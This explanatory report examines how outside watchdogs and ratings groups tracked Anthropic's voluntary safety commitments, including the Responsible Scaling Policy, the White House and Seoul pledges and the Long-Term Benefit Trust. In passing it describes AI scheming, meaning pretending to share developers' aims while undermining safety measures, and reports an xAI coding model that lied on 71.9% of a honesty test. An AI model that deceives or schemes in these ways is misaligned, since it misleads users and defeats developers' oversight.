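# How outside watchdogs have tracked Anthropic's safety commitments

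## What did Anthropic promise, and who outside the company was checking?

Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Since 2023 it has published promises about how it will handle the dangers of its technology: what it will test for, how well it will guard its models against theft, when it will stop training them, and who will choose its board. No law required these promises when Anthropic made them, and no outside body had the job of checking them.

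Anthropic therefore judged its own compliance. Its log of changes to its main safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a self-review from October 2024, which reported "a small number of instances where we fell short" of the letter of the policy and concluded that all of them posed minimal risk. Readers had to trust Anthropic on both the number of lapses and the risk they posed. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who had just started a one-man watchdog site, complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that people paid "almost no attention" to what the companies' safety policies required or whether the companies followed them. He and a few other outsiders took up the job of checking.

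### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Anthropic and six other companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, some much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company publishes "reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" or runs a bounty program for people who find flaws in its systems. Almost nobody outside the company can see how well it protects its model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. The pledge to prioritize research on societal risks would be hard for a company to break.

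The scope of the commitments is also unclear. Those that mention particular models cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples given of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, all of Anthropic's later flagship models are covered, but if it means the day of each release, a strong model that trailed a rival's would not be. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Some of the pledges call for third-party oversight, but the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the companies had not settled who would audit them or hold them accountable.

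### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Two months later, on September 19, 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was much more specific and is the subject of most of the later arguments. The RSP covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, with an AI model as the direct and necessary cause. Its central commitment is to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale outstrips its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures.

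The matching uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised "to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models".

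Biological weapons illustrate the if-then logic. Suppose a model in training starts doing well on tests of whether it could help someone build one, beyond what search engines and textbooks already offer. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin between the warning level and the real danger point. It planned to run them every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the amount of computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). Once a model reaches the warning level, the next step depends on whether the ASL-3 security measures are already in place. These must make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state attackers could steal the weights, and expensive for even a state to do so.

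If the measures exist, Anthropic switches them on and training continues. If they don't, training pauses while Anthropic works out how dangerous the model really is. From there:

- If the test turns out to have been too cautious, Anthropic writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes.
- If the model really is close to the threshold, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its security measures in place.
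- If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and senior staff including the chief executive consider whether to delete them.

Release has a separate requirement. Before anyone inside or outside the company uses an ASL-3 model, world-class experts must attack it with its safeguards running and fail to extract help that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

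This structure is useful to watchdogs because Anthropic wrote down what it would do before it knew when the conditions would be met, so anyone can later compare its actions with its promise. The weakness is that Anthropic designs the tests, runs them, and decides whether one that was triggered was too cautious. A company that badly wanted to keep training could let that desire influence its decision. Still, the promise did include a pause. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) condenses the policy to five commitments, including the pause, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research group on AI governance, describes the original policy in the same terms.

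### Who could change the policy

Anthropic's board could update the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body described below. Anthropic also promised to publish any update before acting on it. The board did not need the Trust's consent, so nobody outside the boardroom had a veto under the policy.

In the 2023 text, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental" and that it could "envisage a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Neither statement was binding, but a reader in 2023 could fairly have concluded that the core of the policy would hold in ordinary times.

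The procedure has changed little since. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also commits the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Anthropic amended the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026 and still calls it "our voluntary framework".

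### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also made a promise about the Trust's power over its board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against stockholders' returns but does not make them accountable to the public for doing so. In September 2023 Anthropic said it would address this by giving five trustees with no financial stake in the company a special class of stock, which would let them elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees' share of the board would grow as Anthropic reached time and funding milestones, but even if those came late, the Trust "will elect a majority of the board within 4 years", which would be by September 2027, counting from the announcement.

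Unlike the others, this promise has legal backing, because Anthropic wrote the new stock into its corporate charter. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, and the supermajority needed grows as the Trust gains power. Anthropic said it included this "failsafe" because the arrangement was experimental. Its announcement did not say how large the supermajorities had to be, so outsiders could not judge how easily investors might use it. The Trust could also have the right to fill a seat and leave it empty, so a watchdog has to decide whether Anthropic promised only that the Trust would have this right or that the Trust would use it.

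### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The strongest commitment applies "in the extreme," when a company cannot keep risks below the thresholds. In that case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all," according to the full text in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

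For most signatories of the Seoul commitments, the hard part was writing a framework. Anthropic already had one, its RSP, so the clauses that mattered most for it were those requiring signatories to adhere to the commitments, be open about how they were carrying them out, and explain what part outsiders played in checking. Anthropic could still revise its RSP without breaking the commitments, because signatories could let their approaches "evolve" if they publicly explained why. It is much less clear whether Anthropic could remove a threshold or a pause altogether and still comply.

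### The watchdogs

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024. He had listed things that the leading AI companies should do for safety and graded several of them against the list, and he later added a page that collected their public commitments. In Stein-Perlman (2024), *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people, and is just me". He also wrote that he had realized some weeks earlier that the site would not get much attention, and that he was launching it largely to find out from readers whether to continue. In one of his first blog posts for the project, published within a month of the launch, he asked whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust was powerless. According to a notice on the site, maintenance ended in September 2025, the same month as the last newsletter issue in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing.

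The Midas Project, a small organization whose executive director is Tyler Johnston, calls itself a "watchdog nonprofit" in a press release that Journal of Cyber Policy published as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. In February 2025, on the opening day of the French summit where the signatories' safety frameworks were due, Johnston published the Seoul Tracker, a report card on each framework. The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, a log of changes to the major companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. Watchtower was still active in 2026, when Gallagher drew on it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* to argue that trouble is predictable wherever companies write their own safety rules and grade their own performance.

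These projects measure different things. AI Lab Watch graded companies against what Stein-Perlman thought they ought to do, whether or not they had promised it. The Seoul Tracker graded them against an agreement they had signed. Watchtower compares a company's policy with earlier versions of that policy and with the company's conduct. A poor grade from AI Lab Watch is therefore not evidence that Anthropic broke a promise, but an entry in Watchtower may be.

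Others have done similar work, including the ratings group SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute, and a changing group of journalists and forum writers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is another example. The edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index that Kulp (2025) reported on in *It's 'kind of jarring'* graded eight companies.

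### Weak, changed and broken

People who say that Anthropic "went back on" a promise may mean that the promise was weak, changed or broken, and each claim needs different evidence. A promise is weak if its wording requires little or lets the company decide what counts. Anthropic's commitment in the first RSP to publish evaluation results "where possible" is a fair example. A promise has changed if Anthropic replaced the text by following its own procedure, in which case the new text has to be checked to see whether it requires less. A promise is broken only if Anthropic did something that the text in force at the time prohibited, or missed a deadline in that text.

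The first RSP called for dangerous-capability tests every three months. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that it had finished one round three days late, a very minor breach. It then changed the policy to allow six months between tests. After that, a five-month gap no longer breached the policy, and anyone unhappy with it had to argue that the six-month standard was too weak.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, it broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Gallagher classifies the same event as "changing the rules", separate from the cases where companies evaded or ignored them. Mowshowitz has a point about reliance, since an employee who joined Anthropic because of the 2023 text is no better off because the board followed its amendment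 procedure. But if every revision counts as a breach, the word no longer distinguishes the cases in which Anthropic had a rule and did not follow it, which are the most useful to an outsider deciding whether to believe the next rule. From here on, this report uses "broken" only for those cases and discusses the harm of revisions separately.

Companies are sometimes accused of breaking promises they never made. In 2024, Politico reported that few companies had given Britain's AI safety institute access to their models before release, and many readers took this as a broken pledge. Stein-Perlman, who had reason to welcome the story, wrote in the comments under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he suspected the companies had never committed to giving the institute early access.

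## How do the watchdogs track promises, and how did Anthropic score?

Anthropic ranked first on AI Lab Watch's scorecard with 27%, on the Seoul Tracker with a B-, and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) with a C+. It ranked second in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, with 80%. The scores differ so much because the raters measured different things, and no score measures the share of its promises that Anthropic kept. The 80% comes closest, but it mostly reflects how much evidence Anthropic published.

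### AI Lab Watch's lists of promises and lapses

Stein-Perlman kept a list of companies' promises on AI Lab Watch, separate from his list of their lapses and from the scorecard. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments*, he asked readers to send him any he had missed. He thought a company that announces a good practice is more likely to follow it and may lead others to copy it. He also wanted companies to distinguish binding commitments from descriptions of their current plans, which matters when someone later alleges a breach. Outsiders can use such a list to see what a company has promised, but they still have to find out whether the company did it.

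The list of lapses, a page called "Integrity", collected cases in which a company had apparently lied, broken its word or behaved in a shady way. When a reader asked why Google DeepMind's section was so short, Stein-Perlman replied under AI Lab Watch's *New page* that people should read only a little into it, because he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and his circle was especially aware of what went on at Anthropic. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic made more commitments and talked more in public, which he considered good but which "entails that they have more integrity incidents". Apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, he knew of no such incidents at Musk's AI company, xAI. He attributed this to xAI never talking about safety and warned readers not to conclude that the company was trustworthy.

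This selection effect can make the company with the better record look worse. Suppose one company makes forty checkable promises and breaks two, while another makes two and breaks one. The page lists twice as many broken promises for the first company, even though it broke 5% of its promises and the second broke half.

To correct for this, a watchdog would have to count the promises that came due as well as the broken ones. It would also need a way to weigh a test finished three days late against an abandoned pause. Stein-Perlman had much of the necessary information but never calculated a rate. He wanted the integrity page to include an overall comparison of the companies, but gave up because he had little confidence in his high-level judgments, "especially the high-level judgments that I could legibly justify".

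### The AI Lab Watch scorecard

Stein-Perlman scored the companies from public information. He grouped his criteria into seven categories and weighted them by their importance for safety and by how much they could reveal. One category concerns "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. The version dated July 13, 2025 has these figures for Anthropic, with Google DeepMind's scores for comparison:

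| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points toward Anthropic's total | Google DeepMind's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 | 29% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 | 8% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 | 56% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 | 4% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 | 5% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.80 | 13% |
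| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 | 26% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 27.47 | 21% |

Each category adds its weight multiplied by the company's score in that category to the total, so risk assessment gives Anthropic 0.27 × 44, or 11.88 points. OpenAI came third with 17%, and the other four companies scored 5% or less.

More than three-quarters of Anthropic's total comes from two categories, risk assessment and boosting safety research. Anthropic earned about one point from the scheming and extreme-security categories, which together carry a third of the weight. The extreme-security category measures whether a company is preparing to protect its models against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations, and no company scored above 5% on it.

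Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". The weights affect the ranking less than one might expect. Anthropic would lead DeepMind by about 26% to 20% if all seven categories counted equally, though DeepMind would lead by roughly 10% to 5% if only scheming, extreme security and planning counted. The scores on individual criteria are harder to check this way because each depends on how one person read the public evidence.

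A commenter on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 100%, 50%, or 37% would mean. A full score would mean doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list, so Anthropic could have kept every promise and still scored 27%. Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

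The first scorecard, from 2024, had drawn sharper criticism. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thought it focused too much on rogue AI. He found the security scores suspicious, since large technology companies had far more experience than startups like Anthropic in protecting valuable assets. He also objected that companies earned points for making voluntary commitments, which they could easily break.

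### Anthropic's corrections

Anthropic had some influence on that first scorecard. In 2024 Stein-Perlman sent several AI companies questions about their safety practices and got almost no answers. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, sent him feedback and corrections, which clarified a couple of the company's policies and included information Anthropic had not previously made public. Stein-Perlman updated the site and raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48, but said he had not resolved all of the feedback and that most of his questions for Anthropic remained open. No other company had sent him substantive corrections by then.

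The corrections presumably made the scorecard more accurate. They also gave a small advantage to the only company whose employee wrote in. Ratings based on public information tend to favor companies that send corrections.

That 48 isn't comparable with the 27% from 2025. Stein-Perlman explained in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* that he had redone the content from scratch, so the lower score is no evidence that Anthropic got worse.

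Hatfield-Dodds later explained why companies so seldom answer in public. Stein-Perlman had published a list of requests, *Asks for Anthropic*, which included letting outside auditors test models before release and publish their findings. Hatfield-Dodds replied that many of the requests were "unimplementable". AI safety had no recognized auditors or audit standards yet, he wrote, and Anthropic would have to decide which of perhaps dozens of applicants to admit, how much access to give them, and who could say what about the results. He disagreed with factual claims behind many of the other requests but did not address each one. He also said that it took a lot of work to say anything accurate in public without revealing something confidential, and that he routinely ran his comments past several colleagues.

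Another commenter was unhappy with this kind of answer. People had repeatedly responded to their criticism of Anthropic by saying that things would look better if they knew what was happening behind the scenes, and the commenter had no way to check. Both complaints seem to me to describe the problem correctly.

 Confidentiality is a real constraint on the company, and it leaves outsiders to grade whatever the company chooses to release.

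### The Seoul Tracker

For the Seoul Tracker, Johnston checked whether each of the 16 original signatories had published a framework that met every component of the Seoul commitments, and graded each framework's quality. The grades cover the written policies and, where there was evidence, how the signatories carried them out.

According to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, fell short on at least one component by February 2025. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade. The Midas Project gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive AI, but found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

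Each letter grade therefore combines compliance (whether the company published what it had agreed to publish) with quality (whether the framework is any good). Anthropic's B- mainly reflects the quality of its framework and is not a finding that Anthropic broke the agreement. Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view.

The Midas Project was more critical of Anthropic a few months later. In *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*, published on the project's website, Kelly (2025) argued that the RSP "falls short of the rigor needed" to protect against increasingly capable AI. This was also a criticism of the policy's strength, and the article did not assign a new grade.

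### Watchtower

Of these projects, Watchtower comes closest to a record of changed and broken promises. Its first method, comparing versions of a policy, works well for finding promises that a company has deleted, but gives much weaker evidence that the company has stopped keeping them. In March 2025, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company still intended to honor them.

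Checking whether a company followed its policy takes more judgment, as the cases in Gallagher's article show. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. Because the framework set a numerical limit, anyone could see the conflict, although xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

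OpenAI's case was less clear-cut. The company classified a model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators concluded that the wording was unambiguous, and no independent body existed to settle the dispute.

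The Midas Project read Google's documents and also asked the company whether it had published new risk evaluations for an upgraded version of its Deep Think system. A spokesperson replied that the evaluations of an older model applied. A week later, Google released a new model with its own documentation, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

Gallagher puts the OpenAI and Google cases under "evading the rules" and the xAI case under "ignoring the rules". None of the article's examples under those headings involves Anthropic. This is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, but it is limited because the article covers only selected cases and a watchdog can't catch a breach that leaves no public trace.

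### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks on how well they manage risk. After Anthropic rewrote its RSP in October 2024, SaferAI cut the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. Its main objection was that Anthropic had replaced some precise thresholds with qualitative descriptions, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model had crossed one. The lower rating reflects a weaker promise and is not evidence that Anthropic broke one, since the company followed its own procedure for amending the policy.

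SaferAI's later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. SaferAI also concluded that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. Vague wording therefore also makes it harder for Watchtower to catch violations.

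### The study of the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance directly. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and applied them to 16 companies. A company got a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest.

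Anthropic got 24 of the 30 points, or 80.0%. OpenAI got 25, or 83.3%, and the average was 53.3%. Anthropic did relatively well on some of the hardest indicators. It was the only company to disclose a program against insider threats, and only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Like every other company, Anthropic got no point for helping citizens understand the technology.

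A zero means only that Wang and colleagues did not find enough published evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. The missing 20% therefore does not mean that Anthropic broke a fifth of its promises. For example, the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, but a company might have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it.

The score can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behavior contradicted them. Companies that made no audio or image generators automatically met the four indicators on watermarking. This helped Anthropic, because Claude produced only text at the time. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have scored 20 of 26, or about 77%. The 80% is best read as a measure of how much Anthropic disclosed about a set of promises.

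### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest of these ratings. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The evidence covered 37 indicators, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give them. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each of six domains, then averaged the domain grades.

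Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, a C+, on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Anthropic ranked first in five domains, with grades from a B+ for information sharing to a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI narrowly led in risk assessment. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic led in every domain.

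The index mainly measures quality and disclosure. One of its 37 indicators is adherence to the Seoul commitments, and another is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index also isn't fully independent of the other ratings, since it uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. Anthropic's first-place rankings in all three therefore partly reflect the same material.

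The reviewers' comments are more directly about promises than the grades are. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers, and they urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3 of its RSP. Axios covered this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after it dropped the pause commitment, because the grade averages so many things that weakening one central promise may not change it much.

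## Which promises did Anthropic keep, change or miss before 2026, and how did it respond?

None of the four main disputes from 2024 and 2025 shows Anthropic clearly breaking a major safety promise while that promise was in force. But Anthropic probably missed one deadline, dropped a promise weeks before announcing the model that would have tested it, and loosened a security standard eight days before applying it. The clearest breaches of the period were small, and Anthropic reported them itself.

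### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the Trust might have no real power over the company. Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large a supermajority stockholders needed to override the trustees. If Amazon and Google held much of the stock, the two companies might easily reach that threshold.

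Stockholders could influence the trustees without voting, since trustees who know that investors can take away their powers may avoid doing anything investors would dislike. Stein-Perlman also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the percentages probably made the company look bad, since publishing them would otherwise do it little harm. That inference is weaker, because companies keep agreements with their investors private for many reasons. He thought it might be enough for an auditor to read the agreement and publish an impression of it, and he did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

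Stein-Perlman also asked whether the Trust was choosing directors on time. Vox had reported that the Trust would elect a fifth director in the fall of 2023. Anthropic did not announce that the Trust had elected a director until late May 2024, shortly after his post. The new director replaced a departing one, so the board still had four members. A commenter suspected Anthropic had timed the news to head off bad publicity, but Stein-Perlman thought coincidence or internal pressure was more likely. He was more troubled to learn that two trustees, whom he considered the Trust's AI safety experts, had left and that Anthropic had not yet replaced them.

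TIME then reported that the Trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents. This reassured Stein-Perlman about the schedule, though not about the investors. But in May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic's website still listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered his question about this by publication.

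The list shows that the board did not have the five members TIME had described, but not how many of the four the Trust had chosen, or whether the Trust had gained the right to fill more seats and left them empty. Anthropic's published deadline for a majority was September 2027. Anthropic therefore seems to have missed the November 2024 date in practice, but it may have kept its promise about the Trust's rights. In the July 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub, a public account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the Trust can appoint a majority "over time", which leaves open whether the Trust had already done so.

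Stein-Perlman's suspicion about the override was largely right. According to a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a supermajority of investors can end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Gioino (2026) described the paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* on the day Anthropic filed confidentially to go public.

Fried regards this "kill switch" as a strength. His main comparison is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could defy its owner, Unilever, and were hard to remove. In 2021 they announced they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars, and Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, which the directors had wanted to prevent. Similarly, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned and the safety-minded directors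 lost their seats. Fried expects trustees who can lose their positions to push more gently and back off when investors strongly object.

Stein-Perlman feared the same behavior that Fried welcomes. Whether it is good depends on what one wants the Trust to do. The Trust can probably nudge Anthropic, but it seems unlikely to hold out against investors over something as expensive as a long pause in development. That makes Anthropic's promise weak, but it doesn't mean the company broke it, since Anthropic disclosed the override in 2023.

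### The 2024 rewrite and the lapses Anthropic reported

Anthropic replaced its first Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0 on October 15, 2024. The new version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made the related rules more flexible. The 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance, while the new one required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

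Anthropic no longer automatically required ASL-3 safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could replicate on its own, and required more testing instead. It also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. But it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. SaferAI lowered its rating of the company, as described above. Stein-Perlman's review, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the procedure for the most important decisions was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. He wanted strong outside audits, though he praised Anthropic for publishing its non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards.

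With the new version, Anthropic published the self-review that admitted to finishing one round of tests three days late. The review listed three other lapses:

- Anthropic changed the tasks it used to test autonomy without amending the policy. An ambiguous passage could have required an amendment.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
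- In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin, and relied on observation and rough predictions.

The second of these seems the most serious, because a weakly tested model can look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low and began tracking such gaps. It dealt with the other three lapses at least partly by changing the policy. It doubled the interval between tests, clarified the ambiguous passage and gave up the fixed margin. These changes may have been sensible, since Anthropic found that the three-month schedule led to rushed work. But if a company relaxes the requirements it misses, outsiders learn little about whether it would meet demanding ones.

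Stein-Perlman also alleged that Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus had wrongly treated an ASL-3 threshold in the policy as a "yellow line", or warning level. A commenter writing as an Anthropic employee replied under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that this was only a difference in terminology. The commenter said a yellow line is the test score above which Anthropic can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. The label matters because the 2023 policy treated warning levels and real thresholds differently.

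In later versions, Anthropic promised to release information "periodically" on internal reports of possible noncompliance. Its public log of updates lists no further lapses for 2024 or 2025. Either there were none worth reporting or Anthropic did not report them there.

### The White House commitments

The White House commitments disappeared from Anthropic's Transparency Hub in early 2025. According to People of Color in Tech, The Midas Project found that the deleted text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic's pledges on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so the deletion could easily look like a political retreat.

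Jack Clark replied in the same thread, "This isn't a change in substance," and added that Anthropic was working on a fix. Later documents support his claim. In version 2.1 of the RSP, published at the end of that March, Anthropic wrote that the policy helped satisfy its White House commitments. By August 28, 2025, Anthropic (2025) had listed the commitments on its Transparency Hub, fourth among eight sets of voluntary pledges.

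An archived copy of the page, dated November 19, 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), also lists them fourth. But the copy mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so someone edited the page after the date printed on it. The copy could therefore come from just before the deletion or from after the repair. To prove what a company removed and when, a watchdog needs its own dated copies.

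Anthropic labels most sections of the page with the pledges they relate to, such as the Seoul commitments. It does not attach the White House safety commitments to any section in the copy dated 2024, the August 2025 version or the July 2026 version. Readers of the two earlier versions could see that Anthropic accepted the White House commitments, but not which of its practices it considered relevant to them.

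A larger change between the oldest and newest versions concerns training on user data. In the copy dated 2024, Anthropic wrote that by default it did not train its models on users' prompts or Claude's answers. In the July 2026 version, it wrote that customers could opt out of training.

The deletion was thus a fairly short lapse in openness, and Anthropic never withdrew the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues' study is a better guide to whether Anthropic carried them out than any comparison of web pages.

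### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on March 31, 2025, before it announced its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It said that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so planning one level ahead "would add unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

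Anthropic disclosed this change more openly in the policy itself than on its updates page. In the changelog on the policy's last page, Anthropic stated that it had decided not to maintain the old commitment and gave the reason. On the updates page, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced, so a reader who relied on that summary would have thought that Anthropic had only added a promise. The page links to a redline for version 2.2 but not for 2.1.

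Lovely reported the change on May 22, 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Before publication, a spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined "ASL" as a set of safeguards instead of a class of models. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this reply to the article and clarified that a redline on the updates page discussed the change, presumably because the redline for version 2.2 reproduces the earlier changelog.

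Anthropic was right about the thresholds. Version 2.1 contains two that go beyond ASL-3:

- **Weapons:** A model crosses the line if it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons program.
- **AI research:** A model crosses the line if it helps to fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

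But Obsolete pointed out that the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold. The new policy had none for ASL-4, and it left the ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined beyond requiring security to protect against theft by states. Anthropic had therefore done about half of what it originally promised. The missing half would have been more useful to outsiders, who could have compared published test results with it.

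Anthropic may also have broken the promise before dropping it, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. The promise applied before *training* an ASL-3 model, and Anthropic released Opus 4 only 52 days after version 2.1 took effect. Training a leading model often takes months, so Anthropic may well have started while the promise stood. But the October 2024 change in terminology had left it unclear what an "ASL-3 model" was, and even in May Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The spokesperson's reference to October adds to the confusion, because the changelog for that version does not mention dropping the promise.

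Lovely asked what a commitment meant if a company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the RSP "at any time", saying the board had to approve changes after consulting the Trust. Lovely thought Anthropic should flag more clearly any change important enough to involve the Trust. That would cover every change, because the policy requires Anthropic to consult the Trust even on changes it calls minor.

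### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

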